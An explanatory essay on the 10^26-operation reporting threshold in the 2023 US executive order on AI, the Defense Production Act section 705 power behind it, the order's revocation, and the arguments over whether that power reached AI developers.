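# The compute reporting thresholds of the 2023 US executive order on AI, and their revocation

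## The 2023 order and the terms needed to read it

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, a wide-ranging directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued the permanent regulation it had proposed. The 10^26 threshold stayed in use because state legislators wrote it into their own AI laws.

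### Models, weights and training compute

The AI models at issue here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. The 2023 order required companies to report who owned the weights, who held them and how the companies protected them.

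Training sets a model's weights. A computer repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Developers usually start with one very large run on general data (pre-training), then do smaller rounds that shape the model's behavior (fine-tuning). A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has learned from broad data, mostly without people labeling the examples, and works across a wide range of tasks. The 2023 order does not define "foundation model" by itself, only "dual-use foundation model", which must also be large and capable, or nearly capable, of tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

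All of this adjusting is done with arithmetic, and an operation is a single arithmetic step. The 2023 order counts both integer operations, on whole numbers, and floating-point operations, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Most AI training uses floating-point operations. AI chips spend much of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and whether that counts as one operation or two can change the total by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), followed the industry's usual practice of counting one calculation of the form D = A × B + C as two operations.

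Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of the machine that does the work. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers used in the early 2020s. Its speed is up to 312 trillion floating-point operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs

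312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

Multiplying that product by the number of chips gives the total number of operations for a larger run. Running at full speed, about 10,000 A100s would take a year to perform 10^26 operations. They would take longer in practice because chips never sustain their maximum speed in a real training run. A developer can reach the same total with fewer chips by running them for longer, or finish sooner by using more.

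The 2023 order sets its threshold for models as a total number of operations and its threshold for computing clusters as a speed, in operations per second. The common abbreviations for the two are easy to confuse, since writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of "floating-point operation" and "FLOPS" for operations per second. Heim and Koessler prefer "FLOP" for the total and "FLOP/s" for the speed.

### Why a regulator would count operations

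The government wanted to know what models could do, and it used compute as a stand-in that officials could measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and share them without being detected. Chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a data center that uses a great deal of power. An outsider can detect such a site and, with some cooperation, count the operations it performs.

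Another advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies make this estimate anyway, because they have to budget for the run. A regulator can therefore ask about a model before it is trained, which is too early to test its abilities.

High totals are also expensive to reach, which keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, against $7 million for 10^25. The true cost would have been higher, because they assume a cheap rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, and leave out salaries and the experiments that come before the final run. But they also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years,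 so a threshold that only a handful of firms can afford to cross will become affordable to more.

Training compute is a weak measure of danger because it tracks danger only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. These correlations are loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, and some specialized models are worrying at small scale, a problem Sastry and colleagues also list. Thresholds also age quickly. The compute behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, or sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold far above existing training runs when officials choose it can become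 one that developers routinely cross within a presidential term.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter, picking out models for closer study, with testing then used to determine what safeguards they need. The reporting duty in the 2023 order fits that description fairly well, because it required companies to provide information about large models but not to get permission to train or release them. It is easier to defend attaching only a light duty like this to a threshold when the measure behind it is crude.

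### Section 4.2 and the rest of the order

The reporting duty was a small part of the order, which fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Its eight policy areas include safety, competition, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in a line-by-line tally.

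Nearly all of these were instructions to officials to write guidelines, hire staff, run pilot projects or deliver reports. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, therefore classes the order as one that applies mainly to government. Section 4.2 was the important exception. Subsection (a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster. Subsection (b) directed the Secretary to set the technical conditions for reporting and provided interim figures, including 10^26, to use until then.

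Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack an AI system as an adversary would, looking for flaws, harmful outputs and ways to misuse it. For instance, testers might try to get a model to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The rest of section 4.2 uses the 10^26 figure for a different purpose, which can mislead a quick reader. Subsections (c) and (d) concern foreign customers who rent computing power from American cloud companies. They were separate from the duty on developers and cluster owners, and President Biden based them on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

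The order gave the Department of Commerce more requirements than any other department, 24 by Stanford HAI's count. Two of its agencies matter for section 4.2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write the guidance on red-team testing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran the reporting. BIS is best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology, but it also surveys American industries that the military depends on, usually at the request of the Defense Department or another agency. Most of these surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and research. BIS therefore already had a working system for questioning companies and keeping their answers confidential, though it wasn't designed for AI models.

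Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce a 90-day deadline, which Harris and Jaikaran calculate as 28 January 2024. They list the same date for the technical conditions, although subsection (b) sets no deadline. BIS sent out its first questions two days before that date. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 presidential actions, including the 2023 order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
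| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the 2023 order |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes a proposed rule for quarterly reporting |
| 11 October 2024 | The period for public comments on the proposed rule closes |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |

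### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them, but presidents since George Washington have done so and nobody seriously disputes that they may. Orders generally govern the actions of officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 study for the House of Representatives quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

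Presidents like executive orders because they are quick. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the administration's reliance on executive powers to Congress's failure to agree on legislation. An order stays in force after its author leaves office, but as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a successor can normally revoke it at once and without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written its contents into a statute. In 1992, for example, George H. W. Bush issued an order on notices to workers about union membership. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked the revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that in 2009. Within three weeks of the 2023 order, Stanford HAI's researchers suggested that its tight deadlines might reflect a wish to get as much done as possible before a change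 of president.

Binding a private company is harder for a president than instructing an official. An executive order has the force of law only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or by Congress. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

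President Biden's lawyers therefore needed a statute for section 4.2(a), and they used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president various powers over industry for the national defense. Richards uses the same act to illustrate how Congress gives power to a president, citing President Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat and poultry plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic. That order used the act's powers to prioritize contracts and allocate supplies, while the AI reporting relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information. Congress gave that power to the president, Executive Order 13603 passed it to Commerce in 2012, and Commerce passed it to BIS.

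A company that wanted to resist the reporting requirement could have argued that Congress never granted a power this broad, so the president had no such power to delegate. It could also have challenged BIS's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an agency's decisions but not the president's. Both arguments would have depended heavily on the wording of the Defense Production Act.

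## The Defense Production Act's power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) less than three months into the Korean War. The original law had seven titles and gave President Truman control over much of the economy, including powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress let those powers lapse after the war, according to Levin's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

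### The three titles still in force

Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. After a series of hurricanes in 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring electricity. In April 2020, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to supply 30,000 ventilators.

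Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to help American companies make more of what the country's defense needs. Levin reports that the Defense Department had four active Title III projects in 1994 and 56 in 2024, and that recent ones have supported microelectronics and graphite.

Title VII, the "general provisions", contains the definitions, the expiry date and several unrelated powers. One of these is section 705, the only DPA power that the 2023 order used for AI reporting. The order did not make any AI company accept a contract, change its production or put government orders first, and it did not pay for anything.

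The titles differ in what a president must do before using them. Under Title I, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious disruption to that market. Under Title III, the president must normally issue a formal determination and notify Congress before buying or subsidizing, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million, though the president can waive these steps in an emergency. Section 705 requires no declared emergency, finding of scarcity or notice to Congress, which made it a convenient basis for a reporting duty with a 90-day deadline.

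### What section 705 allows

The power in section 705 applies to "any person". Congress defined "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups, as well as state and local governments. It also defined "defense contractor", but did not use that term in section 705. A company can therefore receive a demand even if it neither has nor wants business with the military, and the power covers nonprofit laboratories as well as listed companies. The DPA applies only in the United States and its territories, so it probably does not cover a foreign developer with no American presence.

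The president may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. "Otherwise" is broad enough to cover a questionnaire, the form BIS chose for the January 2024 survey, while the proposed rule would have been a regulation. By any of these routes the government can:

- obtain information and require reports;
- require a company to keep records;
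- inspect books, records, premises and property;
- take sworn testimony.

Read literally, the Defense Production Act would let officials inspect a developer's data center, whereas the 2023 order required only information, reports and records.

The main limit is that the president may demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the DPA and the rules made under it. For instance, an official might need a manufacturer's records to check that it filled a priority order first. "Appropriate" is a weaker test than "necessary", and the reference to the president's discretion makes it even harder for a court to second-guess the request.

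A separate sentence adds that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. AI reporting depended heavily on this sentence, because the 2023 order did not use Title I or Title III on developers and so left little else in the DPA to enforce against them. The DPA defines a closely related term, "domestic industrial base", as domestic sources that provide materials or services for national defense, or that the government could reasonably expect to provide them, in peacetime or war. A study can therefore look at firms that might supply the military later. Critics of the 2023 order argued that regular reports on safety testing were not a study of industrial capability.

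Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations with two safeguards. A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet for AI in 2023, because the developers themselves held most of the figures on training compute.

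### The definition of "national defense"

Industry studies have to concern national defense, so a good deal depends on what that phrase covers. Under the DPA it means programs for:

- military and energy production or construction;
- military aid to foreign nations, or help with their critical infrastructure;
- homeland security, stockpiling and space;
- activities directly related to any of these.

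The DPA's definition of "national defense" also covers emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The definition does not mention AI or computing. A lawyer defending the 2023 order would have had to connect AI models to one of the listed programs, and several are plausible. The armed forces could use the models, an attacker could use them against a power grid, and homeland security includes reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism. A model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon fits under homeland security fairly naturally, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to connect to a military production program.

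Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times, adding emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the definition "ever-expanding" and objects that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries. That objection concerns Title III funding and applies less directly to section 705, which provides no subsidies. But both powers depend on the same definition, so each addition also gives officials more subjects to ask about.

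### How the power reached BIS

Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that gave Commerce the section 705 power, also distributed many of the DPA's other powers among the departments. It split the Title I power among six cabinet secretaries by area of expertise. For example, food went to Agriculture, energy to Energy and civil transportation to Transportation, while Commerce received everything not assigned to another department. BIS runs the section 705 surveys and also administers the most frequently used Title I rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, so it had experience with both powers.

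Commerce had already held the power to question companies for eleven years when President Biden issued the 2023 order. The order told the Secretary to use that power on AI developers and cluster owners, and specified what to ask. Cancelling the order would therefore remove the instruction but leave the power with Commerce. In June 2025, five months after the revocation, Levin described the 2012 delegations as still in place.

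BIS calls its ordinary section 705 surveys industrial base assessments, and one of their purposes is to warn when the country is losing the ability to make something. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. According to the summary carried by Newsroom America, the survey is meant to identify the costs, delays and qualification requirements that keep the technique from being used more widely in defense production.

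When BIS conducts surveys under section 705, it usually asks many firms what is stopping them from producing more. AI reporting under the 2023 order instead concerned a small number of developers, was meant to continue indefinitely, and included many questions about whether a product could be stolen or misused. Section 705 does not plainly forbid any of this, and it authorizes "reports" without specifying how often the government may require them.

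### Refusing to answer

A section 705 survey is mandatory. Willfully failing to do what the section requires is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Because the failure must be willful, a company that misunderstood a question or accidentally missed a deadline would have a defense.

Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run at the 10^26 threshold would cost about $70 million, roughly 7,000 times the fine. A developer that cared only about money might well prefer to pay the fine. The prison term is a stronger deterrent because the individuals who decide not to answer could face it themselves.

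The government can also go to court without prosecuting anyone. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. Separately, section 706 lets the government ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the DPA, or for an order enforcing it. A large AI company could easily pay a $10,000 fine, so these court orders are probably the more serious threat, since a judge can keep penalizing the company until it complies.

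Companies have some protections. A person under subpoena may have a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. A business can usually keep its original documents on its premises if it supplies a sworn copy. Section 707 protects anyone who obeys a DPA rule or order from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying it, even if a court later finds it invalid. That could matter to a developer whose contracts with customers or suppliers require secrecy.

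### Keeping the answers secret

The confidentiality rule in section 705(d) was important to developers because the government was asking about some of their most valuable secrets. It protects information if the president considers it confidential or if the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. The company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would harm it. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

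The one exception is that the government may publish or disclose protected information if the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The company cannot veto the disclosure, and section 705 does not require the government to warn it first. The exception is narrower than a general public-interest test. Curiosity about how AI companies test their models would not be enough by itself, but a president who thought a particular model endangered critical infrastructure could probably use the exception to disclose information about it.

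The rule lets any company keep its answers out of public view by asking, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the reports are accurate or whether officials do anything useful with them.

### Rules for making a rule

Under the DPA, BIS could send a questionnaire to selected companies without first consulting the public. Issuing a regulation takes longer because Section 709 requires the government to publish a DPA regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comments, consider all of them, and respond in writing when it issues the final version. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days for comments on its proposed rule. An agency can issue a regulation before taking comments only if the regulation is temporary and the circumstances are urgent and compelling, and it must still take comments before making the regulation final.

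Section 709 also exempts DPA regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary rulemaking provisions. The exemption covers sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the United States Code, but not the judicial review provisions, which start at section 701. A company could therefore still have asked a court to review a final BIS rule.

### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the DPA is temporary. Its sunset clause, section 717, sets a date on which Titles I, III and VII expire, including section 705 but not a few listed sections. By Levin's count, Congress has reauthorized DPA provisions at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for years and sometimes for much less.

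BIS proposed its quarterly reporting rule in September 2024. The rule was meant to be permanent, but the DPA power it relied on was due to expire on 30 September 2025. A standing AI reporting duty under the DPA would therefore have needed Congress to keep renewing the 1950 statute, which seemed likely given the record of renewals.

Congress did not renew the DPA in time, and its temporary provisions lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). After an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, Congress renewed the law retroactively to cover the gap. The 2025 lapse probably ended with the spending law of 12 November that reopened the government. That law extended various expired authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025).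 The 2025 lapse did not affect reporting under the 2023 order, which President Trump had revoked more than eight months earlier.

The DPA was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (GovCon Wire, 2026). As of 5 December 2026, section 705 is still in force. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress was most likely to pass another stopgap, perhaps lasting into February or March. Congress could easily include another short DPA extension in that bill, as it did in September, but the extension would not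 be automatic.

If Congress doesn't renew the Act by that date, the information power might not end at once. Section 705 grants it "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". This seems to conflict with the sunset clause, which ends section 705 along with most of Title VII. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, so the better reading is probably that the power to collect information lasts two years after the expiry. It may be of limited use by then, because a demand would still have to help enforce or administer a law whose main powers had expired. The DPA is clearer that the government can still prosecute a violation that took place before the expiry.

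### What H.R. 7688 would change

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA for five years and rewrite parts of it, including section 705. Representative Warren Davidson introduced it with two Republican and two Democratic colleagues in February 2026, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The table compares current law with the committee's version, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

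| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for demanding information | "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Information "in order to" perform them | Information "essential to" perform them |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for wrongful disclosure | $10,000 | $100,000 |
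| Sensitive personal data | No specific bar | Government may not use section 705 to obtain it |
| Court for challenges to DPA actions | No exclusive court | Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| Expiry date | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The larger fine would still be small for a company that trains frontier models, and the maximum prison term would stay at one year. The bar on personal data would not affect most AI reporting. It covers information about identifiable people that could cause them substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness if exposed, whereas the 2023 order mainly required information about models, weights, security and chips.

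The changes in the first two rows of the table could matter more to an AI developer than the fines, even though they look minor. Without the word "appropriate" and the president's discretion, a company would have a better chance of persuading a court that officials had asked for more than they needed. If the government defended its questions as part of an industry study, the company could argue that the results of red-team tests are useful but not essential to studying the industrial base. The government could answer that whether the military can rely on a model depends partly on how the model behaves under attack, but the court would have less reason to defer to the government.

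Other changes could have the opposite effect. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergency preparedness and response to the definition of national defense, which could make it easier to justify questions about models that might help someone cause an epidemic. The Congressional Research Service also describes a new subcommittee, within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA, that would analyze how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense.

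## Whether that power reached AI developers

No court ruled on whether section 705 covers AI reporting. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of federal powers for the Institute for Law & AI, found that nobody had sued by July 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order six months later, when the regulation a company would most naturally have challenged was still a proposal.

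Lawyers had raised the question almost at once. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, a Time article published two days after the signing, Henshall (2023) quoted the government contracts lawyer Charles Blanchard on the order's use of the DPA. Blanchard's firm, Arnold & Porter, summarized his comments in *AI Executive Order Could Be Open to Legal Challenge* (2023). Another firm, Morrison Foerster, asked in a note to clients, *The AI Executive Order*, whether the required disclosures fell within the president's DPA authority, but did not answer the question.

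### The government's argument

BIS gave its reasons in the introduction to the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register more than seven months after it had sent out the January 2024 survey. Its argument has three premises:

1. Frontier models (the most capable AI models) matter to the national defense, as the DPA defines it.
2. Section 705 lets the government require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the DPA, including information for studies of the industrial base.
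3. Continuing reports on training, security and red-team results are a study of that kind.

To support the claim about national defense, BIS said that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and maneuverable, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further, and thought American defense suppliers would need the models to keep up with foreign competitors. The DPA supports this argument, because Congress wrote into it that the industrial base's international competitiveness affects its ability to support the national defense.

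BIS then gave four reasons for wanting information from developers.

| Reason | What BIS wanted to know | What the government could decide with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Availability to defense suppliers | How many American companies were developing these models, planned to, or had the hardware for it, and what the models were like | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
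| Reliability | How companies trained models to respond to different inputs, and how they tested safety and reliability | How far defense suppliers could use a given model |
| Resistance to cyberattack | Companies' security measures, resources and practices | Which models were secure enough for essential products |
| Preparation for adversaries' use | Dangerous capabilities, including red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication | Whether to invest in countermeasures, or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

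A defense supplier choosing a component would ask about its availability, reliability and security, so those reasons fit an industrial study fairly well. Preparing for adversaries' use fits less well, because it concerns the model as a source of danger rather than a product the military might need. BIS connected it to the industrial base by arguing that the answers would show whether the government had to invest in defenses. That link is plausible but indirect, and I expect a challenger would have focused on it.

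### Do frontier models matter to national defense?

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, rejected the first premise. NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that nobody had yet proven AI vital to the national defense, whereas the case for missile parts or ventilators was obvious. It also doubted that even the most advanced models could help with biological weapons or hacking. As evidence, it noted that nobody had claimed a $5 million prize for an AI model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

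That evidence is now out of date, because models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025. NTU also applied a stricter test than the DPA does. The statutory definition covers programs for military production and "any directly related activity", and does not require each product to be vital.

NTU quoted the purpose of section 4.2(a) as ensuring the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", but it left out the rest of the sentence, which cites the DPA and mentions the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The omitted words don't prove a connection to national defense, but they show that President Biden's lawyers had asserted one from the start.

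BIS's evidence had a weakness that NTU did not mention. The products BIS listed mostly used narrower AI systems, such as software for flying drones or processing radar signals. For general-purpose models, BIS described what they "could" do once suppliers adopted them. A judge who wanted proof of military use in 2024 might have found this evidence weak. But Section 705 allows the government to assess what industry is capable of, and such an assessment can reasonably look ahead.

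James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, made a more careful version of the objection in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), two and a half years before the order. He had no doubt that the DPA applied to AI. But he pointed out that AI is a "universal capacity", not a weapon or a defense function, and that many AI companies had never been part of the defense industry. He expected controversy if the government used section 705 on them.

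If defense suppliers' use of a product makes its whole industry part of the national defense, the definition excludes very little, because those suppliers also use accounting software and office furniture. The government's best answer is probably that the 2023 order covered models with high performance at tasks that pose serious security risks, which is a closer connection to national defense than ordinary commercial use.

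### Shortages, emergencies and permanent reports

Ashley Mehra made the most detailed case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She argued that the DPA's text and history limit it to securing goods and services that the country needs for its defense. She accepted that section 705 is broad and would give the president "significant discretion" over reporting by AI developers, but argued that this discretion exists only for administering the DPA, so the DPA's purposes limit what the government may ask.

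Mehra's history of the act supports a narrow view of those purposes. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand mining and military production. Gerald Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Jimmy Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels, and Ronald Reagan to support rare earth mining and microelectronics. Donald Trump and Joe Biden used it to speed up vaccine production. In each case the president wanted to increase the supply of something or get it sooner. The 2023 order demanded what Mehra called "abstract knowledge" about a product that was not scarce, in a market she put at more than $214 billion in revenue over the following year. She suspected the information would really be used to design future AI regulation.

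An opinion article in The Hill made the same criticism, contrasting the Defense Production Act's usual priority orders and loans with reporting duties on a technology used across the whole economy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that using Title VII to govern frontier models went against the marginal role Congress intended for it.

But most of this history concerns Titles I and III, whereas the government has used Section 705 largely to collect information. BIS and its predecessors have surveyed industries from rare earths to underwater acoustics and satellite imagery, and they assessed the American AI industry in 1994, according to Baker and to Bullock and colleagues. Officials also use surveys to find out whether something is scarce, so the power would be much less useful if they had to prove a shortage first.

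A court that adopted Mehra's reading would also have to reject several recent uses of the DPA by presidents of both parties. She applies it consistently, concluding that President Trump exceeded his authority under the act when he used it to keep meat plants open, and that President Biden did so when he used it to speed up the supply of baby formula. Her account of the AI order's purposes is less fair, because the passages she quotes about labeling AI content, discrimination and displaced workers come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle, not from section 4.2(a).

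Republican members of Congress had raised a simpler objection at a House hearing on the order in March 2024. The chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, called this use of the DPA executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", according to the House transcript. She said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. She also cited a letter to the Commerce Secretary in which 20 state attorneys general argued that the reporting had no legal authority.

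Bullock and colleagues called the arguments critics had made publicly by mid-2024 "legally dubious". One was that AI was not a national emergency. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the act's declaration of policy expressly includes defense needs in peacetime. Another was that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, but the reporting duty did not restrict production.

They were more troubled that the reporting had no end date, since earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a particular time. They also recalled that President George H. W. Bush, in his signing statement on the DPA's 1992 renewal, objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the lives of Americans who owned and worked in businesses. Bush signed the law anyway, and a signing statement does not bind a court, but his objection shows that the power caused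 discomfort long before the dispute over AI.

BIS replied that a fast-moving industry needs an "ongoing assessment". This is the weakest part of its case. Section 705 sets no limit on how long a study may last, but a study that never has to finish or answer a defined question starts to look like supervision. BIS could have strengthened its position by setting an end date, or by committing to publish findings about the industry periodically without revealing any company's answers.

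### How close the connection has to be

Mehra proposed that a court might have tested for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. She reads *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) as requiring this connection. In that case, a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton that penalized government contractors for permanently replacing striking workers. Clinton had relied on a law about government purchasing, which let him do what he considered necessary to carry it out. The court struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports her test less than she suggests.

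Under her version, the government would have to show a concrete connection to defense capabilities, identify specific threats, and tie each measure to a tangible defense need. General worries about competition or misuse would not be enough. Yet she thought that an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, to guard against foreign adversaries, could well survive. She also thought the government could lawfully require developers to evaluate and train models to counter cyberattacks. If the DPA can support disclosures of that kind, her dispute with President Biden is mainly about the order's stated purpose and breadth, not about whether the act reaches AI developers.

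The four reasons in the proposed rule partly meet her test. They mention hostile actors and defense products, and describe decisions that the answers would inform. But BIS did not identify any planned purchase, subsidy or priority order that it needed the information for.

A challenger could therefore have argued that the industrial study was a pretext for overseeing AI safety. The Commerce Department had lost a roughly similar case in 2019, when the Supreme Court stopped it from adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match the department's stated reason. The government was more open about its motives in the AI order, which listed safety and reliability among its aims from the beginning, and the military has its own reasons to care about both. I think the government would more likely than not have won on this point for security measures and reliability tests,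 but I am less certain about the broad category of "other information" on safety and national security risks.

### Major questions and judicial deference

Critics also invoked the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *Unpacking the Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Rinehart warned that agencies acting on the 2023 order could face challenges under the doctrine, using the Federal Trade Commission as his example. Mehra applied the doctrine to section 4.2.

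She admitted she had no dollar figure for the cost of complying. She argued that the reporting requirements were economically significant because companies would need staff and systems to prepare the disclosures, and might have to delay products. She cited the 694 AI bills that legislators introduced in 45 states in 2024 as evidence of political significance. The Washington Times (2024) reported a related argument from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who told the March hearing that the order looked more like legislation than a legitimate use of executive power. But he was counting requirements across the whole order, and nearly all of them applied to officials.

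The economic argument looks weak beside the cases in which the doctrine has mattered. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, an article by a Pentagon official on the DPA's legal risks, notes that the student loan program the Supreme Court struck down in 2023 would have cost between $469 billion and $519 billion. The Court described that as ten times the amount it had found sufficient in an earlier case, which suggests a figure of around $50 billion. BIS estimated that its AI rule would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Even at $1,000 an hour, that is

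5,000 × $1,000 = $5 million a year,

or one ten-thousandth of $50 billion. BIS may well have underestimated the work, but it would have had to be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Political significance is harder to measure. AI regulation would probably count as politically significant if the government were claiming power over the whole industry, but requiring answers to questions is a much smaller claim of power. Section 705 also uses unusually plain language to authorize the government to demand information. Baker called it "clearly written" and its authority "strong", and he expected many judges to look no further than the text where its meaning was plain.

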